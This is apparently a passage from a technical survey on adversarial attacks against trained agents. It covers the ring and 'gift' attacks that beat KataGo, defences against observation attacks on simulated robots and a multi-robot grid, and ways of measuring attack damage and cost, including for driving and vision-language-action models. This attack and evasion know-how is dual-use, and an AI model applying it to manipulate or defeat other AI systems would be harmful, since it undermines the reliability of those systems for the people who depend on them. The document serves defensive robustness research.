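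Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional human-like settings, and that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as any others. KataGo's own estimates support them. In a sample of 250 games, its value head gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. So KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on. The mistake was narrow, because the adversary couldn't win once KataGo used 32 or more visits. It also took little skill to exploit, since a program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search.

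The later adversary answers the objection better because it won by capturing stones, which doesn't depend on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues trained it against a patched KataGo that couldn't pass while it still had moves to make outside its secure territory. The first adversary lost every game against the patched version, but the new one beat KataGo with and without the patch. The patch also created a weakness, because in some positions every move loses stones and passing is correct. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

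### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The new adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. It captures the whole ring by filling its remaining liberties, and KataGo can't recover from the loss.

A person would usually anticipate this. One simple defence is to capture the small group inside the ring, which gives the ring more liberties. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and is often corrected just one move before the capture.

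David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that the network miscounts the liberties. The network passes information about a group from point to point, and in a ring that information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties more than once. Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring could drastically change KataGo's evaluation, even when it hardly affected the real state of the game. This shows that the ring shape matters, but not that double counting is the reason. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them.

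The adversary ranked at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. This forms a cycle like the one among the simulated robots, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and almost any amateur beats the adversary.

### How much search helps the victim

The table shows the adversary's win rate against KataGo without the patch. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

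| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so searching this much is not a practical defence. The last two figures are rough. With only 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could be between about 58% and 84%.

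More search helps KataGo when it reaches far enough ahead to include the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made a losing move against an older version of the adversary. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But as the adversary trained against victims that searched more, it learned to put KataGo in a lost position longer before the capture. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of games that the older version won, and 8.4 moves before it in games that the final version won against KataGo at 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion visits.

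### The adversary's training bill

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary's training used at most 14% as much computation. A later estimate of 21,681 GPU-days for KataGo lowers that figure to 10%. The last part of the adversary's training improved its results only slightly against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. A version that had used 7.6% of KataGo's computation won 94% of games, and the final version won 95.7%.

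The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. As a share of KataGo's training, the attack is about eight times smaller measured in games than in computation, mainly because the victim's search makes each game require a lot of computation, especially in the later stages of the curriculum. Computation is only one measure of the resources an attack uses, but it is more informative here than the number of games or environment steps.

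### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also played the adversary against two other superhuman programs without training it further. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make.

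People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would normally be almost certain to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, cyclic attacks also work against the programs Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

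Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days and unlimited access to KataGo's network, but once the games were public, a skilled player could exploit it without either. An attacker could also find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits. They roughly estimate that reaching 90% would take 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 1,200 to reach 94% against the KataGo that had not trained on rings. The defence did not remove the weakness, but it may have increased the compute needed to exploit it about eightfold.

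A team led by FAR.AI, a research institute, followed up this work in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which tested later versions of KataGo and two defences that the team developed. The table gives the adversaries' win rates against victims using different amounts of search, and each attack's training compute as a share of the victim's. A dash means the paper's main comparison has no figure.

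| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, further training | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, further training | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
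| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer network | Ring, further training | – | – | 78% | 467% |

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year, but the "gift" attack beat it in a different way. In this attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. To limit the damage, KataGo would have to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack's success fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

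Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. The FAR.AI team then trained another adversary, which used larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The 9% compute figure in the table includes training the older adversary that this one started from. The new training took only 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the victim's total, so an attacker who already has an adversary may be able to update it with little compute. Pelrine learned this version of the attack too and beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

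The FAR.AI team also alternated between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. In each defence round, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play. With 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. After nine rounds, however, the last adversary still won 42% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits. The team trained another adversary that had not taken part in these rounds, and it won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This suggests the defence made new attacks harder to find, at least when the victim searches a lot. The defence also made the victim slightly weaker at ordinary Go, as the original KataGo won 66% of games against it.

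Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. However, the victims kept losing to new kinds of ring, which a human player would see as easy variations on one idea.

KataGo and the other programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. If this caused the weakness, a transformer might avoid it, because it can relate distant points directly. The FAR.AI team trained a transformer-based program from scratch and estimated that it played at about the level of a top professional at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

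The adversary used 467% as much training compute as the victim, but this figure is a poor measure of how hard the attack was, because the victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary started with 2,223 GPU-days of earlier training. Its further training took 409 GPU-days. The experiment shows that the weakness does not require convolution, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. The FAR.AI team suspects that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

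### Work since then and the position in 2026

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, their measure of the original adversary's chance of success fell from 70% for a purely convolutional network to 24% for the mixed one. But the test used an old attack, and both networks were small and learned from human games, so the result may not carry over to a program as strong as KataGo.

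KataGo's networks were still improving as of May 2026, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, and KataGo has since added support for transformers. The newest KataGo network in the FAR.AI team's experiments dates from May 2024, and the team did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so the experiments don't establish how easily an attacker could beat the 2026 versions. Measuring the resources an attack now requires would mean training a new adversary against a current network at high search.

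## Agents trained to resist observation attacks

Most of the hardened agents used to test observation attacks are trained with PPO. The standard tests use four simulated MuJoCo robots, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Four training methods, SA-PPO, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR, produce most of the hardened agents. An attack that defeats an agent trained with one of these methods may have little effect on an agent trained with another.

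### A penalty on sudden changes of action

Zhang and colleagues introduced SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO) in 2020. It adds a term to PPO's loss that penalises the policy wherever a permitted false observation would change its action distribution a lot:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_t)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\ \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary clipped objective with its sign flipped, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the MAD attack solves the same maximization as the one inside the brackets. The training program can search for the maximum with gradient steps or compute an upper bound on it by convex relaxation, which passes the whole range of permitted inputs through the network and returns bounds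 on each output. Neither method needs extra environment steps.

The smoothness penalty treats each state separately and ignores what happens later. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, the wide bridge may be the better choice. The penalty steadies the agent's steering on whichever bridge it takes, but gives it no reason to prefer the wide one.

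### Training against a learned adversary

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, exposes the agent to attacks that plan ahead. If $J(\pi, \nu)$ is the return of agent $\pi$ under adversary $\nu$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi, \nu)$$

where $\nu$ must keep every report within $B(s)$. The training program alternates between the two sides. It freezes the agent and updates the adversary against it, as in SA-RL. It then freezes the adversary, collects new experience and updates the agent on the ordinary rewards. The agent sees only false observations, so its task is partially observable even if the original task is not. For this reason, ATLA agents often have a memory.

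Alternating updates to the agent and the adversary may never solve this objective. An agent that trains against a weak adversary learns to resist only weak attacks, and either side can lose earlier progress as it adapts to the other.

PA-ATLA, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, uses the same loop with PA-AD as the adversary. On Ant, this adversary outputs 8 numbers at each step instead of 111.

### Estimating the worst case from ordinary experience

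Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid training an adversary altogether. Because a false observation does harm only through the agent's action, their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), only needs to know which actions the adversary could induce in each state. If $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ is that set, the value of an action under the worst attack satisfies

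$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')\right]$$

Suppose a lander earns 2 points for a step and arrives in a state where permitted altimeter errors could make it fire its engine at anything from 40% to 70% of full thrust. If the value is lowest at 40% thrust, where it is 10 points, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the step is worth $2 + 0.99 \times 10 = 11.9$. The training program can calculate this from a normal flight because the calculation doesn't depend on what the lander did next.

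WocaR trains a second critic on these values and uses it in the policy's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa_1 L_{\text{worst}} + \kappa_2\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[w(s_t) \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_t)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\ \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)\right]$$

The term $L_{\text{worst}}$ favours actions with a high $\underline{Q}$, which pushes the agent towards the wide bridge. The last term is SA-PPO's penalty, weighted by $w(s)$ in each state. In the PPO version, $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a \underline{Q}(s,a)$, so the weight is largest in states where a wrong action would reduce the return the most.

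Convex relaxation gives a set that contains every action the adversary can induce and possibly some that it can't, so the estimate would never be too optimistic if the critic were exact. In practice the critic is a neural network, so the estimate could still be too optimistic.

### What the defences cost

The table gives the training time for each method in Liang and colleagues' experiments, in millions of environment steps and in hours. Plain PPO took 2 million steps on Hopper and 10 million on Ant. Step counts for Walker2d and HalfCheetah match those for Hopper.

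| Method | Addition to PPO | Hopper, steps | Ant, steps | Hopper, hours | Ant, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Smoothness penalty | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| ATLA | SA-RL adversary | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | PA-AD adversary | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| WocaR | Worst-case critic, weighted penalty | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

Nakanishi and colleagues put ATLA and PA-ATLA at 10 million training steps on Hopper and 20 million on Ant, exactly twice the figures Liang and colleagues give. Liang and colleagues may have left out the steps that train the adversary, since their total for ATLA on Ant is no higher than their total for SA-PPO.

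Training for fewer steps can weaken the agent. On Ant, a PA-ATLA agent scored 1,765 under PA-AD after 7.5 million training steps, compared with 2,986 after 10 million.

### How each agent fares against each attack

Liang and colleagues tested every agent with the same attacks. For SA-RL and PA-AD, they trained 100 adversaries against each agent and reported the lowest score:

| Task and victim | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
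|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, plain PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3,616 | 3,541 | 3,277 | 2,390 | 2,579 |
| Ant, plain PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
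| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| Ant, WocaR | 5,596 | 5,284 | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |

The agents tend to be strongest against the attack they trained with. SA-PPO's penalty targets the same changes as MAD, and on Ant its agent's score did not drop under MAD but fell below zero under PA-AD. MAD is a weak attack on every agent, so this contrast alone is weak evidence. Comparing ATLA with PA-ATLA gives better evidence because the two differ mainly in their adversary. Under PA-AD, PA-ATLA agents beat ATLA agents on all four robots, by 1,024 to 2,766 points. Under SA-RL, ATLA agents did better on all four, but only by 71 to 243 points, which is less than the typical variation between episodes.

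The ranking of the attacks therefore depends on the agent. On Hopper, PA-AD does more damage than SA-RL to the ATLA agent, but SA-RL does more to the PA-ATLA agent. Testing the PA-ATLA agent only with PA-AD, supposedly the stronger attack, would give a worst score of 2,521 and miss the score of 1,529 under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL does more damage to plain PPO, while PA-AD does more to every hardened agent.

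The same problem appears in Atari games. With a budget of 3 grey levels out of 255, a DQN agent trained with the smoothness penalty still scored 1,176 in Bank Heist under PGD, but only 489 under PA-AD. A WocaR agent scored 1,214 under PGD and 754 under PA-AD.

An agent's measured robustness also depends on the algorithm used to train the attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC). On Walker2d, their SA-PPO agent scored 4,101 against the PPO-trained adversary and 293 against the SAC-trained one. On Hopper, the PPO-trained adversary was stronger: the agent scored 1,528 against it and 3,686 against the SAC-trained one. Testing only against PPO-trained adversaries can therefore overstate an agent's robustness.

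In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran PA-AD with 432 combinations of attacker settings, such as learning rates, against agents from six defences. They picked out the most damaging 5% of combinations for each defence and found little overlap between defences. An attacker who tunes PA-AD on one hardened agent and reuses the settings on another is therefore likely to overestimate how robust the second agent is.

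Andam and colleagues' scores only partly fit the earlier pattern. PA-AD was not the most damaging attack on their PA-ATLA agents in any of the three tasks they tested. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent scored 1,624 under Robust Sarsa and 3,737 under PA-AD. However, their ATLA agent on HalfCheetah scored lowest against SA-RL, the attack it had trained with.

### Defences that later tests ranked differently

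Different studies also disagree about which defence is best. The table gives the lowest score that each study found for each method:

| Task and method | Liang and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 2,512 | 2,839 | 3,796 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 2,576 | 3,504 | 343 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 3,840 | 3,235 | 1,934 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 4,269 | 1,566 | −89 |
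| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 1,042 | 281 | 401 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 1,224 | 2,359 | 222 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 2,248 | 1,625 | 1,624 |
| Walker2d, WocaR | 2,722 | 3,791 | 185 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR was the best of the four in Liang and colleagues' tests and the worst in Nakanishi and colleagues'. On Ant, its lowest score was 3,164 in the first set of tests and −637 in the second.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in training. Andam and colleagues gave every method 2 million steps and the same small network without memory, which puts ATLA at a disadvantage because it splits its steps between the agent and an adversary. They also tested each method on its own, without the smoothness penalty that earlier work had often added. Nakanishi and colleagues kept that penalty in most of their ATLA and PA-ATLA agents.

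The attacks also differed. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, about ten times as many as Liang and colleagues, and a wider search can only lower the minimum. The code may also contain errors. Andam and colleagues found that the published implementations build on one another and have all inherited a faulty search procedure from SA-PPO, and that WocaR's code omits the state weights described in its paper. Each of the three studies introduces its own defence and ranks it at or near the top, so independent tests would be more convincing.

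### A virtual adversary for off-policy training

PPO discards its experience after each update. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC reuse old experience, so they usually need far fewer environment steps. ATLA is hard to combine with off-policy algorithms because the agent keeps changing, so the adversary has to learn from fresh experience with the current agent.

Nakanishi and colleagues solve this with virtual alternative training, or VALT. The adversary's gain is the agent's loss, so a critic that estimates the agent's value under attack also shows what the adversary wants, with the sign reversed. Let $V(s, \hat{s})$ be the value, in true state $s$, of what the agent does after seeing $\hat{s}$. The virtual adversary chooses its report with probability

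$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-V(s, \hat{s})/\alpha\right)$$

from among the permitted observations. If one report leads to a value of 10 and another to 12, then with $\alpha = 1$ the adversary picks the more harmful one 88% of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, it does so only 55% of the time. The adversary is "virtual" because it never collects experience of its own. One version of VALT trains a network to imitate this distribution, and the other mixes random noise with a PGD attack.

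The table gives the lowest score across all attacks in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, with training steps in millions. The VALT column shows the better version for each task.

| Task | Best PPO-based defence | Plain SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT | VALT's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 (ATLA, 10) | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 1 |
| Hopper | 1,806 (ATLA, 10) | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 0.5 |
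| Walker2d | 3,791 (WocaR, 2) | 337 | 5,180 | 4,981 | 1.5 |
| Ant | 3,196 (SA-PPO, 10) | −1,953 | 68 | 2,757 | 3 |

VALT's clearest success is on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, most of the improvement over the PPO agents comes from SAC itself, since SAC without any defence does nearly as well. On Walker2d, the simple smoothness penalty beats VALT, and on Ant, a PPO agent with that penalty beats it. VALT still needs far less experience than training SAC agents in alternation with a real PPO adversary. When Nakanishi and colleagues did this, it took 5.5 to 13 million steps, and the agents' worst scores were lower than VALT's on all four tasks.

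### Reweighting normal episodes

Andam and colleagues' method, adversarial importance sampling or Advis, estimates the worst case without an adversary or a second critic. Importance sampling uses episodes from one policy to estimate the return of another, by giving more weight to episodes that the other policy would produce more often. Advis applies it to a hypothetical policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which is the agent under attack. Convex relaxation gives the range of action distributions that the adversary could cause. Within this range, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ makes each recorded action with a positive advantage as unlikely as possible and every other recorded action as likely as possible. An episode's weight is then

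$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Suppose an attack could cut the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise that of a bad one from 0.1 to 0.2. An episode with two such good actions gets a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and one with two such bad actions gets $2^2 = 4$. The weighted average return estimates how the agent would do under attack, and the training program can, for example, penalise the gap between this estimate and the normal return.

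These products quickly become extreme. If each of a hundred steps has a ratio of 1.1, the weight is nearly 14,000, so a few episodes could dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues therefore apply the weights over short stretches of an episode, cap some of them, and raise the perturbation budget gradually during training.

Advis had the highest worst-case score in all three tasks, with 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d, though its lead over SA-PPO on HalfCheetah was small. On Walker2d, Advis did better against the most damaging 2% of attackers, but SA-PPO had the better average against wider groups, such as the most damaging 10%. Advis took 1.67 hours to train on HalfCheetah with a batch size close to that of the other methods, compared with 2.19 hours for SA-PPO and 4.57 for PA-ATLA.

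### Attacks that are too strong to learn from

An attack that ruins every episode teaches an agent nothing, because all its actions then lead to the same poor result. In their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues limit the harm an attack may do in each state instead of fixing its size. Let $Q^{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable return without an attack, $Q^{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack, and $Q^{\xi}$ the best achievable under attack $\xi$ by a policy that has adapted to it. The attack must satisfy

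$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \geq Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

With $Q^{\text{clean}} = 100$, $Q^{\text{worst}} = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent must still be able to earn 68 points. The attack can therefore be strong on open ground, where the agent has time to recover, but must be mild on a narrow bridge the agent has to cross.

The best achievable returns are unknown in a large task, so Schott and colleagues instead use the returns of a slowly updated copy of the agent, and train a critic to predict its return for each attack size. They then choose sizes that mostly stay within the limit.

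The test used a SAC agent for HalfCheetah that had already learned to run. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size resisted that size well but did not resist much smaller or much larger ones well, which is another case of agents resisting mainly what they trained against. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, and training with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave the best returns at every size tested. The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the agents trained for 30 million steps, 30 times as many as VALT used on the same robot.

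Nakanishi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained one version of VALT on Ant entirely with adversarial observations. The agent became too pessimistic and training failed. An even mix of true and adversarial observations generally worked better. WocaR also makes training harder gradually, with a perturbation budget that grows and a worst-case term that starts at zero.

### A team of robots on a grid

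*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applies these defences to a team of four robots that share an 8 × 8 grid and have to reach their goals within 64 steps. Each robot sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and all four use the same PPO policy. An attack can make a robot see a wall that isn't there, and the robot may block a neighbour when it turns aside.

The first defence, Adv-PPO, replaces 30% of the training observations with attacked ones. It also adds SA-PPO's penalty and a penalty for changes under random noise, which takes less compute. Ahmed computes the attacked observations on a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When they were computed on the current policy instead, the policy soon stopped exploring and settled on fixed actions. Ahmed also keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack, rather than the one with the highest reward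 without attacks.

The second defence fine-tunes the result for 50,000 steps with a smoothing term called MACER, which rewards the policy for keeping its preferred action under Gaussian noise. If the policy still prefers that action with probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that chooses its action by vote over many noisy copies of the observation provably keeps it for any change with an $\ell_2$ size up to $\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is 0.13. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy that the robots use, which processes each observation once.

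Ahmed tested 21 settings that covered FGSM, PGD and three kinds of sensor noise. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The last two columns come from a separate check that used PGD from five random starting points.

| Policy | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst of 21 settings | PGD, budget 0.20 | PGD, budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
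| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

The worst-case improvement from 2.5% to 77.5% is uncertain because the source of the 2.5% is unclear. Ahmed attributes it to FGSM with a budget of 0.20, but plain PPO scored 72.5% under PGD with the same budget. FGSM can do more damage than PGD to an agent, but a 70-point difference would be surprising. The 2.5% may instead come from one of the noise settings, which use no gradients. Under PGD, the better defence beats plain PPO by 10 points at the smaller budget and 33 at the larger.

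MACER contributes even less on average, at 2.4 percentage points over the 21 settings (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9). Ahmed did not test the policies against a learned adversary such as SA-RL or PA-AD, so their true worst-case performance could be lower.

### The price in normal performance

Hardening barely reduced the performance of Ahmed's robots, but the effect varies between tasks. In Liang and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, plain PPO scored 7,117 without an attack, WocaR 6,032 and SA-PPO only 3,632. On Hopper, all the hardened agents scored higher than plain PPO. VALT's agents on HalfCheetah scored about 6,000 without an attack, compared with 10,985 for plain SAC. Hardening may lower scores on HalfCheetah because running fast requires sharp reactions to small changes in the body's position, which a smooth policy can't provide.

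Whether hardening an agent is worth the loss in return without attacks depends partly on how often attacks happen. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attacks cut plain PPO's return to −660 and WocaR's to 4,269. At these returns, WocaR has the higher average once the attacker interferes in more than about 18% of episodes. If a single failure is unacceptable, average return is the wrong measure, and the hardened agent may be preferable even if attacks are rare.

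Smoothing a policy does not always make it safer. Ahmed also applied MACER after training, by teaching a new policy to copy the hardened one under noise. This gave the largest guaranteed radius in the study, but only 57.5% of robots reached their goals without any attack. The new policy had entered situations that its teacher had never visited, where it had learned nothing useful.

### Other kinds of disturbance

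A robot outside a simulator also has to cope with worn joints, delayed commands and unfamiliar objects. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 273 perturbation settings, which cover changes in observations, actions, physics, rewards, timing and the meaning of a scene. The algorithms include ATLA and a version of it that adds memory and SA-PPO's penalty, but not WocaR or PA-ATLA.

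The main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms. On a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, the robust methods averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points more under the strongest. Both groups scored lower under the strongest disturbances. The averages combine methods built on different base algorithms, so not all of the lead comes from the defences.

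Robustness to false observations carries over to some other disturbances. The extended version of ATLA did best of the online methods when Chen and colleagues disturbed observations, and also when they disturbed actions. Both disturbances make the agent do something other than what the true state calls for, so practice with one may help with the other. Under changed physics or delayed commands, the best method was a SAC agent trained in simulators with randomly varied physics, although this training did not target delays.

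Delays especially harmed walking robots, which lost about two-thirds of their score, because they can fall if a correction comes late. Chen and colleagues also combined several disturbances in a hopping task and a pushing task. The extended ATLA agent and the strongest agent trained from recorded data both fell below half their normal scores.

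## Measures of attack efficiency

An efficient attack does a lot of damage with little effort. Researchers measure both damage and effort in several ways, and which attack looks better often depends on the measures they choose.

### What an attack achieves

For an agent that performs a task alone, the usual measure of damage is the fall in return. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, automate the search for attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment. They divide the fall by the size of the normal return, so that they can compare tasks:

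$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected return without an attack and $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected return under attack. A fall from 99 points to 49 gives $D = 0.5$. If the attacked return is well below zero, $D$ exceeds 1, so a single task can dominate an average. Against DreamerV3 agents on 26 Atari games, WMAttack averaged a $D$ of 1.03 and the better rival search averaged 0.50. Private Eye alone had a $D$ of 7.1 under WMAttack. Without that game, the averages are 0.79 and 0.42, so WMAttack still leads, but by less.

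In a two-player game, the natural measure is the adversary's win rate. It depends on how researchers count draws, since some adversaries in Sumo Ants rarely won or lost.

The measure for a targeted attack is the share of episodes in which the victim does what the attacker wanted. This requires a threshold for success, such as the 5 cm that Bai and colleagues allowed around the wrong location. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that write out their reasoning, warns that a loose threshold can overstate the danger. A strict threshold can miss small deviations that add up as the car keeps driving.

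Some papers also report the action-flip rate, the share of steps at which the attack changes the victim's action. It is a poor measure of damage. In a simulated arm-reaching task, WMAttack's best attack changed 94% of the DreamerV3 agent's actions but reduced its return by only 14%. In Pong, the best attack changed 32% of the actions, and the agent lost nearly every point. With continuous actions, a change counts as a flip once it passes a small threshold, and many such changes are harmless.

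### What an attack costs

| Cost | Formula or unit | Attacks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | $\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_p$, at most $\epsilon$ for each observation | Observation attacks |
| Share of steps attacked | $n/T$, for $n$ attacked steps out of $T$ | Timed attacks |
| Queries | Number of times the attacker runs the victim's policy | Black-box attacks that search for a perturbation |
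| Environment steps | Copies of the environment × steps per iteration × iterations | Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning |
| Compute | GPU-days, or passes through the network | Comparisons between different algorithms |
| Time per decision | Milliseconds per observation | Observation attacks in real time |

These measures aren't interchangeable, because some don't apply to every attack. For example, an adversarial policy has no perturbation size, and FGSM uses no environment steps. Even closely related measures can give different results. In the *Less is More* driving tests, the random attack and the PPO-trained every-step attack both altered every observation, but the trained attack used fewer perturbations per episode because it caused crashes sooner.

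Counting queries requires a rule about what one query is. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attacks robot policies that act on images and written instructions, and counts every action sampled from the victim as one query. Running the victim for $R$ episodes, with $K$ decisions per episode and $q$ samples per decision, costs

$$Q = R \times K \times q$$

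Running 10 episodes of 40 decisions each, with 2 samples per decision, takes 800 queries. The paper's total also includes the queries spent on rejected candidates, on checking whether the attack is feasible and on verifying the result. Finding an attack may take thousands of queries even if running it takes only one.

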